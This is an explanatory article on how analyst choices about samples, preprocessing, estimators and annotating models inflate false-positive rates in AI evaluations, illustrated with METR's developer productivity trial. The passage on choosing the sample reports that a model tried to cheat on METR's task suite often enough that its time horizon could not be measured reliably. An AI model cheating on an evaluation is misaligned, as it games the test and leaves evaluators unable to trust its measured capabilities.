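# False-Positive Rates from Analyst Choices in AI Evaluations, and the Placebo Tests That Measure Them

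## False positives, labels and analyst choices in an AI evaluation

An AI evaluation measures what an AI system can do, or what people can do with its help. Many evaluations end in a comparison. They might find that model A scores higher than model B, that people work faster with an AI tool, or that a model does better on public test items than on private ones (a hint that it saw the public ones in training). A false positive occurs when the analyst reports a difference that doesn't exist. Some false positives are unavoidable, because the performance of people and models varies from task to task. Statistical tests keep the false-positive rate at a known level, usually 5%, but only if the results do not influence how the analyst handles the data. The analyst gets from the data to a conclusion in several steps (selecting samples, preprocessing, scoring, estimating and testing), and most of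 these steps allow more than one defensible choice.

### From raw data to a claim

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested whether developers finish tasks faster with an AI tool. The researchers work at METR, which evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, in software projects they already knew well. Before each task, the developer forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI, and afterwards the developer reported the time spent.

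The raw data are a list of tasks, each with a forecast, a time and a tag showing whether AI was allowed (136 tasks) or disallowed (110). The claim drawn from these data is that allowing AI made tasks take 19% longer. METR (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, as 2% to 39%.

To get from the list to the claim, somebody had to decide which tasks count. Developers left 13 assigned tasks unfinished and deliberately dropped another 24, most often because the task proved too hard. Another 25 tasks, early in the trial, had received their tags under a different randomisation scheme. Then came preprocessing. For 27 tasks the code had not yet gone through review when the trial ended, so the time spent on changes after review was missing, and Becker and colleagues filled the gap with the average for tasks carrying the same tag. Last came the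 estimator, the formula that turns the cleaned data into one number. Theirs was a regression on the logarithm of time:

log *T* = α + β·*AI* + δ·log *F* + ε

Here *T* is the time a task took, *AI* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The estimated slowdown is exp(β) − 1. Becker and colleagues also report what happens to the estimate when some of these decisions go another way:

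| Step | Main analysis (19% slowdown) | Alternative | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | Keep the 25 early tasks | Drop them | 20% |
| Samples | Keep all developers | Keep only those who left no assigned task unfinished | 21% |
| Samples | Keep all developers | Keep only those who finished every AI-disallowed task | 42% |
| Preprocessing | Fill missing review time with the average | Fill it with one hour for one tag and zero for the other, in both directions | 14% and 23% |
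| Preprocessing | Use self-reported time | Use the length of the screen recording, where one exists | 25% (self-reports on the same tasks: 24%) |
| Estimator | Regression with forecasts | Plain ratio of average times | 34% |

The 19% and 34% estimates differ because random assignment happened to give the AI-allowed group slightly harder tasks, and the regression adjusts for this difference but the ratio does not. The average forecast was 116 minutes for that group and 106 minutes for the other.

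Each row is an analyst choice, meaning a decision about samples, preprocessing or estimator that could defensibly have gone another way. One complete set of these choices is a specification, and it yields one estimate and one p-value. Because the choices combine, a handful of them produces dozens of specifications. In this trial, every alternative in the table still gives a slowdown, so the direction of the result does not depend on any one of them. Its statistical significance is less secure, because an interval that starts at 2% corresponds to a p-value of roughly 0.03, and Becker and colleagues obtained somewhat wider intervals when they resampled developers first and then tasks within developers.

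The label is the tag whose relation to the outcome is being tested, here "AI allowed" or "AI disallowed". In other evaluations the label is model A or model B, or public or private item. An annotation is a score or category that a human or a model judge gives to an item. Becker and colleagues also annotated 143 hours of screen recordings, marking at a resolution of about ten seconds whether the developer was writing code, reading, prompting an AI system or idling. They call these marks labels, as machine-learning researchers usually do, but they are annotations in the sense used here. The difference matters when an analyst shuffles the labels, because shuffling randomly reassigns the tags among the tasks while each task keeps its time and its annotations. If an annotator knew which tasks had AI and marked them more harshly for it, that bias stays in the annotations, and shuffling will not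 expose it.

### The null hypothesis, the p-value and two error rates

The null hypothesis is the assumption that there is no difference, here that allowing AI has no effect on how long tasks take. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as far from "no difference" as the one observed. If an analyst declares a difference whenever the p-value is 0.05 or less, the test's nominal, or stated, false-positive rate is 5%. The actual false-positive rate, also called the type I error rate, is how often an analyst following the whole procedure would declare a difference when none exists.

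*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) sets out the conditions under which the two rates agree. A p-value is calculated on the assumption that the null hypothesis is true and that the rest of the statistical model is correct, including that nobody used intermediate results to decide which analyses to present. A small p-value therefore shows only that the data are unusual if all these assumptions hold, and it does not show why. The null hypothesis may be false, chance alone may have produced a large error, or the analyst may have picked this p-value because it was small. For the same reason, the cut-off has to be fixed before the data come in.

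In *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, Colquhoun (2014) simulated 100,000 comparisons between groups with identical true averages. As expected, 5% gave a p-value of 0.05 or less, and the p-values were spread evenly from 0 to 1. When there is no true difference, a p-value is a random draw from that even spread, so an analyst who tries several specifications has several chances of getting a false positive.

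The false-positive rate is the share of tests that come out positive when no difference exists. It does not give the share of published findings that are false, though people often confuse the two. That share is calculated over all positive results, so it also depends on how many real differences there were to find. In Colquhoun's example, 100 of 1,000 tests concern a real effect. With 80% power (the chance of detecting an effect that is there), the tests detect 80 of the 100. Of the 900 tests with no effect, 5% also come out positive, which makes 45. So 45 of the 125 positive results, or 36%, are false, although the false-positive rate is 5%. If half of the tests concern real effects, the share of false findings falls to 6%.

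The terminology is inconsistent. Colquhoun calls the share a "false discovery rate" and, at one point, a "false positive rate". *A response to critiques of 'The reproducibility of research'* (Colquhoun, 2019) uses "false positive risk" for the chance that a claimed effect is mistaken.

Researchers still dispute what share of significant results are false positives in practice. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, argued from simulations that for most study designs a claim is more likely false than true, and listed flexibility in analysis among the causes. Jager and Leek later estimated the share at 14% from 5,322 p-values in the abstracts of medical journals, according to *Estimating the false discovery risk of (randomized) clinical trials in medical journals*, though their method drew criticism. Both sides have to guess or infer how many tested effects are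 real. An experiment can measure the false-positive rate directly because that rate doesn't depend on how many effects are real. Raising the false-positive rate also raises the share of positive results that are false. If analyst choices raised the rate in Colquhoun's first example from 5% to 20% without changing power, 180 of 260 positive results would be false, or 69%.

### The permutation test

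Most p-values are based on a formula for how the data vary, but a permutation test gets its p-value by shuffling labels. In an invented example, a developer has eight tasks and randomly picks four to do with AI. The tasks with AI take 62, 75, 81 and 90 minutes, and those without take 30, 41, 48 and 55. The averages are 77 and 43.5 minutes, a difference of 33.5.

Suppose AI made no difference to any of the eight tasks. Each task would then have taken the same time in either group, and a different random draw would have changed only the labels. There are 8!/(4!·4!) = 70 equally likely ways to choose which four tasks get AI. The analyst computes the difference in averages for each one and counts how many differences are at least as large, in either direction, as the observed 33.5 minutes. The AI group contains the four slowest tasks, so only two assignments give a difference that large: the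 actual one and the reverse, with AI on the four fastest. The two-sided p-value is 2/70, or about 0.029.

With eight tasks split four and four, the smallest possible p-value is 2/70, about 0.029. If the 62-minute task had been done without AI and the 55-minute task with it, the difference would be 30 minutes, four assignments would match or exceed it, and the p-value would be 4/70, about 0.057. Only a perfect separation of the two groups therefore counts as a difference at the 5% cut-off, so the actual false-positive rate is 2.9% instead of the nominal 5%. The possible p-values quickly become more closely spaced as tasks are added. Twenty tasks split ten and ten allow 184,756 assignments, and for larger sets analysts draw a random sample of reassignments instead of listing them all.

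The arithmetic is the same as in Ronald Fisher's tea experiment, published in 1935, which Hemerik and Goeman (2019) re-examine in *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea*. A lady claimed she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. Fisher prepared eight cups, four of each kind, and served them in random order. If she could not tell the difference, her chance of picking the right four was 1/70. Hemerik and Goeman stress that this holds even if she had a fixed preference for some pattern of answers, because the calculation relies on the random order of the cups, not on randomness in her answers.

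The same reasoning applies to the developer. The test remains valid even if the times are heavily skewed and the tasks resemble one another, because it treats the times as fixed and uses only the randomness from drawing lots. Fisher called randomisation "the physical basis of the validity" of a test, a phrase that *What is a randomization test?* (Zhang and Zhao, 2022) takes up. Ritzwoller and Romano (2024), in *Randomization Inference*, state the general result that such tests control the type I error rate exactly in samples of any size when the required symmetry holds, although the range of problems with that symmetry is somewhat limited.

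Even when the draw is fair, the guarantee holds only under what Zhang and Zhao, following earlier statisticians, call the sharp null hypothesis, that the treatment changes no unit's outcome. If AI sped up some tasks and slowed others by the same amount, the average effect would be zero but the sharp null would be false, and the 70 shuffles would no longer show the results that other assignments would have produced. The shuffles must also follow the same procedure as the real draw. Becker and colleagues flipped a coin separately for most tasks, which for eight tasks gives 256 possible assignments, including all eight with AI. An analyst may still use only the 70 assignments with four AI tasks, because a fair coin makes them equally likely.

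Randomly deciding whether developers may use AI on a task doesn't control which tasks they submit or finish. In METR's follow-up experiment, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and newer tools, 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. The comparison is still fair for the tasks they submitted, but those tasks no longer represent their work as a whole. Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. This is a worse problem because the finished tasks in the two groups are no longer a random split. The raw estimates were that AI reduced task time by 18% for returning developers (interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for new ones (15% reduction to 9% increase). METR calls the signal unreliable and thinks the true speedup is probably larger.

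In many AI evaluations, labels such as whether a test item is public are not assigned at random. An analyst can still shuffle the labels, but the p-value then depends on the assumption that the units are exchangeable, meaning that swapping their labels would not change the joint distribution of the data if the null hypothesis were true. Zhang and Zhao reserve the name "quasi-randomization test" for this case, because the same computation can provide much stronger or weaker evidence depending on whether the labels were randomly assigned.

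### What researchers call a placebo test

A permutation test shuffles the labels in a data set to measure how unusual one result is. The same shuffling can also check the analysis. In a placebo test on reassigned labels, the analyst runs the pipeline on many data sets with randomly reassigned labels, where any difference it reports is a false positive, and counts how often it reports one. If the nominal false-positive rate is 5% but the pipeline reports a difference in 20% of the data sets, something in the pipeline is producing extra false positives. The hard part is deciding how much of the analyst's work each rerun should repeat.

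Social scientists use the term "placebo test" more broadly. In *Placebo Tests for Causal Inference*, Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe define it as a search for an association that should be absent if a study's assumptions hold and may be present if they fail. They collected 110 such tests from political science journals and sorted them by whether the researcher alters the outcome, the treatment or the population.

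One study they discuss uses all three kinds of placebo test. Peisakhin and Rozenas estimated whether Russian television news had moved Ukrainian voters towards pro-Russian parties in 2014 by comparing precincts with stronger and weaker reception. Because places with good reception might have favoured Russia anyway, they ran three tests. The first replaced the outcome, checking whether reception was correlated with the share of Russian speakers, which the broadcasts could not have changed. The second replaced the treatment, using the signal for Russian sports channels instead of news. The third replaced the population, repeating the analysis among people with satellite television, who did not depend on the terrestrial signal.

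The developer trial includes its own placebo outcome test. The forecasts came before the coin flip, so permission to use AI cannot have affected them, and a large gap between the groups would have cast doubt on the randomisation. The gap between 116 and 106 minutes had a p-value of 0.28.

Eggers and colleagues also sort placebo tests by the kind of assumption they check. The Ukrainian tests check for bias, meaning an estimate that is off target on average. Others check distributional assumptions, roughly whether the stated uncertainty is too small. Their example is Achen and Bartels's claim that shark attacks in 1916 cost Woodrow Wilson votes in New Jersey's beach counties, with a p-value of 0.01. Fowler and Hall reran the analysis on 593 combinations of coastal state and election year without shark attacks. They found a statistically significant difference in 27% of them, compared with the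 5% or so expected from a sound test. In 32%, the estimate was larger than the original, which suggests a p-value nearer 0.32.

A placebo test on randomly reassigned labels measures a false-positive rate, as Fowler and Hall did. In the typology, it alters the treatment. Fowler and Hall had to find elections without shark attacks and then argue that New Jersey in 1916 resembled them, and Peisakhin and Rozenas had to assume that sports broadcasts do not sway voters. Random reassignment needs no such argument, because a label assigned after the fact cannot have affected anything. But it also breaks the link between the label and whatever the real label was associated with. If the public items in a benchmark are older and easier than the private ones, shuffling the labels removes those differences on average, so the placebo test can return the expected 5% while the real comparison is biased.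 A check for that kind of bias has to alter the outcome or the population, or use a substitute treatment with the same associations as the real one, as the sports signal was meant to have.

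## How choices of sample, preprocessing and estimator raise the false-positive rate

An analyst who tries several specifications and reports a difference whenever any of them is significant can report false positives far more than 5% of the time, even if every test is sound.

### The arithmetic of several tries

Suppose an analyst tries *k* specifications whose p-values are independent of one another. When no difference exists, each p-value stays above 0.05 with probability 0.95, so all *k* of them do with probability 0.95^*k*. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore

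1 − 0.95^*k*

This gives 9.75% for two specifications, 23% for five, 46% for twelve and 64% for twenty. An analyst can reach twelve with just three rules for dropping failed runs, two ways to score refusals and two estimators (3 × 2 × 2).

Specifications applied to one data set are rarely independent, because they reuse most of the same numbers. If two specifications always gave the same p-value, trying both would leave the false-positive rate at 5%. Most pairs fall between this case and independence. For two-sided tests whose statistics are jointly normal, which is roughly true in large samples, correlation can only lower the rate, so 1 − 0.95^*k* is the maximum for *k* specifications.

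Suppose an evaluator compares two equally good models on a test set split at random into two halves, and may report the result for the whole set or for either half. The halves share no items, so their results are independent, and the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 9.75%. Testing the whole set as well raises this chance by less than a third independent test would, because the whole set contains the same items and its result is correlated with theirs. If *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the test statistics for equal halves, the statistic for the whole set is (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2, which has a correlation of about 0.71 with each of them.

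Testing the whole set adds a false positive only when the whole set is significant and neither half is, which requires both halves to show effects in the same direction. With *z*₁ = 1.4 and *z*₂ = 1.5, the halves have p-values of 0.16 and 0.13, but the whole set has *z* = 2.05 and a p-value of 0.04. Such cases make up about 1.7% of data sets, which brings the total false-positive rate to about 11.5%. Three independent tests would give 14.3%.

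The false-positive rate keeps rising if the evaluator can redraw the split. Ten random splits of a large test set into halves, plus the whole set, give the evaluator 21 specifications and about a 41% chance of finding at least one significant difference. With enough splits, the evaluator will almost always find one, because some half will exaggerate whatever small gap chance has produced. Subsets defined by a real characteristic raise the rate in the same way. *Heterogeneity estimates in a biased world*, for example, simulates researchers who analyse women only, men only and the whole sample.

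### The 2011 simulations

*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) introduced the argument in its current form, although the psychologist Adriaan de Groot had already described the problem as one of multiple testing and selective reporting. Simmons and colleagues called the open choices "researcher degrees of freedom". In a real experiment, they had 20 students listen to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental piece, then give their birth dates. After adjustment for their fathers' ages, the students who had heard the Beatles song were almost a year and a half younger than the others (p = 0.040). A song cannot change anyone's date of birth, but the researchers obtained this result from real data and standard methods, by making choices that they at first left out of their account.

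Simmons and colleagues measured the effect of such choices by generating 15,000 data sets with 20 observations per group, all drawn from the same normal distribution. They counted a false positive whenever at least one of the permitted analyses was significant.

| Choices left open | Rate at the 5% cut-off | Rate at the 1% cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome: either of two correlated measures, or their average | 9.5% | 2.2% |
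| Sample size: test, then add 10 observations per group and test again | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Adjustment: with or without gender, or its interaction with treatment | 11.7% | 2.7% |
| Conditions: any pair out of three, or the trend across all three | 12.6% | 2.8% |
| Outcome and sample size | 14.4% | 3.3% |
| Outcome, sample size and adjustment | 30.9% | 8.4% |
| All four | 60.7% | 21.5% |

None of the four choices raises the false-positive rate above 13% by itself, but together they raise it to 60.7%. Tightening the cut-off to 1% lowers the combined rate to 21.5%, which is still more than twenty times the nominal rate.

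The 60.7% rate applies to an analyst who will try every option and report any significant result. It does not estimate how often psychologists report false positives, since many analysts try fewer options or decide on some of them beforehand. The rate could also be higher than 60.7%, because the simulation leaves out other common choices, such as excluding participants. According to Simmons and colleagues, it is often unclear which analysis is best, and researchers who want a significant result can easily persuade themselves in good faith that the analysis that produced it was the right one.

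Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023), in *Big little lies*, confirmed the role of correlation by simulating 12 ways of searching for significance. An analyst who could choose among ten uncorrelated outcomes had a false-positive rate of roughly 40%, as the formula predicts, and the rate fell as the outcomes became more correlated. The rate stayed about the same between 30 and 300 observations per group, because when there is no difference, p-values are spread as evenly in large samples as in small ones. A benchmark with thousands of items therefore does not protect against such a search.

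### Choosing the sample

Analysts choosing a sample must first decide which runs to count. METR (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks to estimate its time horizon, the length of task (measured in the time a person needs) that a model completes half the time. The model tried to cheat more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software, and the estimate depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts. Research & Development World reports a horizon of about 11.3 hours if the attempts count as failures, which is METR's standard rule, above 270 hours if they count as successes, and 71 hours if they are discarded, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours for that last estimate.

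Discarding runs is not a neutral choice because, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out, it removed data from some of the most informative tasks. The scoring rule also affects how Sol compares with other models. At 11.3 hours, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, but the other rules could put it ahead of both. METR published all three figures and called none of them a robust measurement. An analyst who reported only one could have chosen among very different conclusions.

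Analysts have many more choices when they split the data into subsets. In one analysis of why AI had slowed down the developers in METR's trial, Becker and colleagues grouped tasks by the developer's experience with Cursor, an AI code editor. Tasks done with more than 50 hours of experience, all of which came from one developer, showed a speedup of roughly 25%, which could suggest that the slowdown disappears with practice. After publication, a second developer reported that he had misstated his experience, which was over 100 hours before the study began. Moving his tasks into the group changed the estimate to roughly zero. Becker and colleagues had warned that they had too little data to test many subsets for significance, and they describe these analyses as speculative.

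The selection can also be part of the measure. Evaluators sometimes report the share of tasks a model handles "reliably", along with its success rate on those tasks. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) considers a model that succeeds 80% of the time on every task. An evaluator runs each task ten times and calls it reliable if at least nine runs succeed. By luck alone, 37.6% of tasks count as reliable, and their average success rate in the same runs is 93%, though they are no easier for the model than the rest. When Lijo selected tasks using half of the runs and measured success on the other half, the estimate returned to 80%.

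Deciding when to stop collecting data by looking at the results raises the false-positive rate. In simulations by Simmons and colleagues, a researcher who starts with 10 observations per group, tests after each further observation per group, and stops when the result is significant or each group reaches 50 gets a false positive 22% of the time. Starting with 20 lowers the rate to 16%, and testing only after every 20 further observations lowers it to 10%. In a survey they cite, about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to stopping this way. The temptation to do so is at least as strong in AI evaluation, where another batch of model runs may cost very little. With no upper limit on the number of runs, repeated testing at the 5% cut-off would eventually produce a significant difference between two identical models.

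### Choosing the preprocessing

Outliers are a common preprocessing problem in measurements of time, such as a person's reaction time or the time an agent takes to finish a task. Simmons and colleagues reviewed roughly 30 articles in one psychology journal and found that researchers variously excluded the slowest 2.5% or 10% of responses, responses more than 2, 2.5 or 3 standard deviations above the mean, or responses slower than a fixed limit, which ranged from 1 to 5 seconds. Each rule is defensible, so an analyst can justify any of them afterwards.

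*The hazards of dealing with response time outliers* measures how much choosing among such rules raises the false-positive rate. In simulations where both conditions had the same distribution of response times, choosing the best result from three methods doubled the rate, and choosing from six tripled it. Both rates are lower than the formula gives for independent tests (14.3% and 26.5%, starting from 5%), because every method keeps most of the same observations.

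*Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* points out that trying several outlier rules raises power as well as the false-positive rate, because it gives an analyst more chances to detect a real difference. Whether the added power offsets the added false positives depends on the starting power. Suppose, as in Colquhoun's example, that 100 of 1,000 tested effects are real. With power of 20% and a false-positive rate of 5%, 45 of 65 positive results are false, or 69%. If trying several rules doubles both rates, 90 of 130 are false, which is still 69%. But power that starts at 80% can't double. If it rises to 90% while the false-positive rate doubles to 10%, the share of positive results that are false increases from Colquhoun's 36% to 50%. In both cases the reported p-value is wrong because it isn't adjusted for the number of rules tried.

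Taking logarithms of task times changes what the analyst estimates. A regression on log time estimates the typical proportional change per task, so a 10% slowdown counts equally on short and long tasks. Comparing average times gives long tasks more weight. Lijo constructs an example in which an AI tool slows down short tasks and speeds up long ones. The log analysis shows tasks taking 10.5% longer with the tool, while the comparison of averages shows them taking 10.4% less time. Both results are correct because they measure different quantities. If the tool had no effect on any task, both true values would be zero, and an analyst free to report either estimate would have two correlated chances of a false positive.

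Evaluators of language models must also decide how to treat refusals and answers that the scoring program cannot read. In an invented example, models A and B each receive a separate random sample of 1,000 questions. Model A answers 700 correctly and 200 incorrectly and refuses 100. Model B answers 730 correctly and 270 incorrectly. If refusals count as wrong, B leads by 73% to 70%, with a p-value of about 0.14. If refusals are dropped, A leads by 78% to 73%, with a p-value of about 0.02. Counting refusals as wrong measures how often a user gets a correct answer, whereas dropping them comes closer to measuring what the model knows, provided it does not mainly refuse questions it would have got wrong. An evaluator who picks the rule after seeing both results can choose which model wins. The choice of prompt, and of the model that judges the answers, gives the evaluator more specifications to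 choose from.

### Choosing the estimator

An estimator may adjust for other variables, such as task difficulty. Adjustment makes an estimate more precise when the variable predicts the outcome, and randomisation keeps the comparison fair with or without it. But the false-positive rate rises when analysts decide whether to adjust after seeing the results. In the 2011 simulations, letting analysts choose whether to include gender or its interaction with the treatment raised the rate to 11.7%, although gender had no relation to the outcome.

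Even if an analyst tries only one specification, its false-positive rate can exceed the nominal rate if the estimator treats related observations as independent. Tasks done by the same developer tend to resemble one another, as do a model's answers to the same question. If AI helps some developers and hinders others, a trial with 16 developers provides less information about AI's average effect than the number of tasks suggests. Lijo simulated trials in which each worker completed 15 tasks and the effect of AI varied between workers, and recorded how often a 95% confidence interval missed the true value, which should happen 5% of the time.

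| How the analyst computes the interval | 16 workers | 60 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Resample individual tasks | 12.2% | 11.0% |
| Resample whole workers | 9.0% | 6.4% |
| Leave out one worker at a time, with a small-sample correction (jackknife-*t*) | 5.0% | 5.1% |

When the true effect is zero, an interval that excludes zero is a false positive. Resampling individual tasks produces false positives at more than twice the nominal rate, and adding workers barely helps because the method ignores the grouping of tasks by worker. Resampling whole workers accounts for this grouping but needs many workers to become accurate.

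Dependence raises the false-positive rate more in cross-validation, a common way to compare machine-learning models when data are scarce. In 10-fold cross-validation, the analyst divides the data into ten parts called folds, trains a model on nine, tests it on the remaining one, and repeats this until every fold has served as the test set. Doing this for two models gives ten differences in performance. These differences are not independent, because any two training sets share most of their examples, but many researchers apply a paired t-test, which assumes that they are.

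If each of *K* differences has variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is σ²[1 + (*K* − 1)ρ]/*K*. The t-test estimates this variance from the spread of the differences. Correlated values lie closer together, so the estimate averages only σ²(1 − ρ)/*K*. With *K* = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the true variance is 2.1 times the average estimate, and the false-positive rate is about 15% if the differences are normally distributed. Repeating the procedure 30 times gives 300 differences, which the t-test treats as independent. If the correlation stays at 0.1, the false-positive rate rises to about 74%.

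Zeng, Li and colleagues measured similar rates in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, a preprint from May 2026. To create a comparison without a true difference, they made two copies of a data set and scrambled the correct answers for the same share of examples in each, choosing the examples independently. An algorithm therefore had the same expected performance whichever copy it was trained on. Across 420 scenarios built from four data sets, the paired t-test and the similar Wilcoxon test had an average false-positive rate of about 19% with one round of 10-fold cross-validation. The rate was 77% with 30 rounds and approached 100% as more were added. Analysts often repeat cross-validation because it makes their estimates more stable, but the added stability raises the false-positive rate of an invalid test.

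Some studies enter every test example into the t-test separately instead of averaging within folds. On one of the four data sets, this raised the false-positive rate for a single round from 24% to 38%.

Zeng and colleagues also searched five years of biomedical articles in journals with an impact factor of at least 15. Among 210 studies that clearly tested differences between folds, 204 (97%) used a test that assumes independence. The share was no lower in journals with stricter reporting rules or in studies that shared data and code, and Zeng and colleagues say they had made the same mistake in their own earlier work. The 97% applies only to these 210 studies, not to machine-learning comparisons in general. Of 1,875 studies that compared models, 1,008 did not clearly report any test or confidence interval, and most of the others either used a different kind of statistic or described their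 method too vaguely to be counted. These rates also don't carry over to benchmarks that test finished language models on a fixed set of questions, because those benchmarks don't involve cross-validation.

Corrected tests exist, but choosing one is another decision. The most common correction assumes that the correlation between folds equals the share of data held out for testing. With 10-fold cross-validation, its false-positive rate clearly exceeded 5% in 44% of the scenarios, though it passed under a different simulation design. Zeng and colleagues propose their own test, which repeatedly splits the data into two non-overlapping halves and cross-validates within each. Each split yields two independent results, from which the analyst can estimate the variance and the correlation. This test kept the false-positive rate near 5% in their simulations, but independent researchers still need to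 test it.

### METR's developer trial, analysed again

Several of these choices affect the result of METR's early-2025 trial, which had 16 developers and 246 tasks. Becker and colleagues estimated a 19% slowdown, while the plain ratio gives 34%, and they attribute the gap to slightly harder tasks in the AI-allowed group. Lijo, an independent researcher who prepared his October 2026 preprint with substantial help from Anthropic's Claude, re-ran the regression on METR's public data and reproduced its published figures exactly. He then separately varied whether to adjust for the developers' forecasts and which kind of average to compare. All his intervals use the jackknife-*t* method.

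| Average compared | Adjusted for forecasts | Unadjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean, from a regression on log time | 18.8% (−0.2% to 41.6%) | 23.0% (0.8% to 50.0%) |
| Arithmetic mean, reflecting total hours | 24.0% (0.4% to 53.2%) | 33.7% (8.7% to 64.4%) |

The harder tasks therefore explain only part of the gap. Changing the average while keeping the adjustment moves the estimate from 18.8% to 24.0%, and removing the adjustment then moves it to 33.7%. The adjusted and unadjusted methods estimate the same quantity, because randomisation makes the two groups of tasks equally hard on average over many draws.

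But the two averages can differ even in an unlimited sample. Becker and colleagues convert their regression coefficient into a ratio of average times, which requires the unexplained part of task time to be unrelated to whether AI was allowed. In their data, this part varies somewhat more when AI was allowed, with a standard deviation of 0.66 on the log scale against 0.60. A wider spread means more very long tasks, which raise the arithmetic mean more than the geometric mean. If log times are normally distributed, this alone turns 18.8% into about 23%. The same data therefore support both the claim that developers took 19% longer on a typical task with AI allowed and the claim that AI increased their hours by 24%.

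Whether the 18.8% estimate is statistically significant depends on how its confidence interval is calculated. METR's interval runs from 1.6% to 39.0%, which excludes zero, while the jackknife-*t* interval runs from −0.2% to 41.6%, which includes it. To compute the jackknife-*t* interval, Lijo removed one developer at a time, re-estimated the effect and used the variation among the 16 results to measure uncertainty. This raises the standard error on the log scale only from about 0.080 to 0.082. Most of the widening comes from the number by which the standard error is multiplied. METR used 1.96, which is correct for large samples, whereas the small-sample method treats 16 developers as 16 pieces of information and uses 2.13. The p-value rises from about 0.03 to just over 0.05.

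There are reasons for both methods. In Lijo's simulations, the jackknife-*t* was the only one of three methods to keep its nominal rate with 16 workers, although he simulated the ratio of arithmetic means and not the log regression. Becker and colleagues note that they randomized each task separately and did not choose developers at random, and that statisticians do not necessarily recommend grouping by developer under those conditions. Grouping is appropriate if the claim is about a larger population that the 16 developers represent, and not only about those developers. The two accounts also disagree about what METR did. Lijo describes the published interval as grouped by developer, while Becker and colleagues write that their default method treats tasks as independent and that they found similar intervals either way.

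A result this close to the cut-off will often change with small decisions. With a standard error of 0.080, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 25%, and Lijo calculates that detecting a 10% effect would take about 1,350 tasks and correspondingly more developers. But sensitivity to a choice does not show that anyone exploited it. METR's headline is the smallest of the four estimates, whereas an analyst searching for the most striking slowdown would have chosen 34%. Becker and colleagues also published the 34% figure and several alternative intervals themselves. Lijo says he is noting the sensitivity, not giving a verdict.

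All four estimates in the re-analysis are positive, three of the jackknife-*t* intervals exclude zero, and the fourth barely includes it, so the re-analysis does not show that the slowdown is a false positive either. Because the estimates all come from the same 246 tasks, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four separate trials. They also cannot be used to calculate the false-positive rate of METR's procedure, which depends on what the researchers would have reported if the random assignment had come out differently.

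## How much inflation has been measured in AI evaluations

Researchers can measure how often a procedure reports false differences by rerunning many analyses under different choices. They have done this for one common choice in AI evaluation, which language model to use to annotate the data. For other choices, such as which of many tested models to publish, they have instead estimated how much selection inflates a score or how likely a claim is to be wrong.

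### Choosing the model that annotates

Social scientists often have a language model annotate texts and then test whether two groups of texts differ. For example, the model might mark each sentence in Conservative and Labour manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing so that a researcher can compare the parties. AI evaluators do much the same when they use a model to score the answers of two systems. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often the choice of model and prompt leads to a wrong conclusion. They call such errors "LLM hacking", even when they are unintentional. The choice of model and prompt changes the data themselves, so any false positives it causes add to those from later choices of sample or estimator.

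Baumann and colleagues took 37 annotation tasks from 21 published studies, including tasks on political stance, hate speech, misinformation and humour. Each task already had human annotations, and they dropped texts on which the annotators disagreed. They then had 18 language models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and GPT-4o families annotate the same texts with five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million annotations.

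Next they wrote 2,361 hypotheses, each of which splits a set of texts into two groups and asks whether some category is more common in one of them. Some splits used facts about the text, such as the author's party or sex. Others used the presence of a keyword, the length of the text or a random draw. The group a text belongs to is its label, and the model's verdict on the text is an annotation. For every hypothesis they fitted the regression

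logit P(*y* = 1) = α + β*x*

where *x* is the group and *y* is the annotation. They fitted it once with the human annotations and once for each combination of model and prompt, about 1.4 million regressions in all. If the human annotations showed no significant difference and the model's annotations did, they counted a false positive. They also counted differences that the model's annotations missed and differences that came out significant in the wrong direction.

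| Annotator | False positives | Missed differences | Reversed differences | Combined risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.7% | 45.8% | 13.2% | 45.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 26.9% | 32.4% | 4.2% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Annotations assigned at random | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

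Across all 18 models, the false-positive rate ranges from 26% to 33%, five to six times the nominal 5%. This is the rate for a researcher who picks one plausible model and prompt without looking at the results.

The last column shows the study's best-known result, that the best models lead to a wrong conclusion about one time in three and the smallest about one time in two. Baumann and colleagues calculate this combined risk by adding the three error rates and dividing by two, which gives the chance of a wrong conclusion when half of the hypotheses are true nulls. Random annotations have a combined risk of 52.6%, almost the same as the smallest Llama model. They produce less than a third as many false positives as that model, but their combined risk is high because they miss nearly every real difference.

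Larger models do better mainly because they miss and reverse fewer differences. In the Llama family, the false-positive rate stays flat from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. It falls with size in the Qwen2.5 and Gemma families, but Qwen3-32B has a higher rate (30.3%) than Qwen3-1.7B (26.7%). This mixed trend gives little reason to expect that better models alone would bring the rate down to 5%. All 18 models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the rates may not hold for current systems.

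### Why annotation errors create false differences

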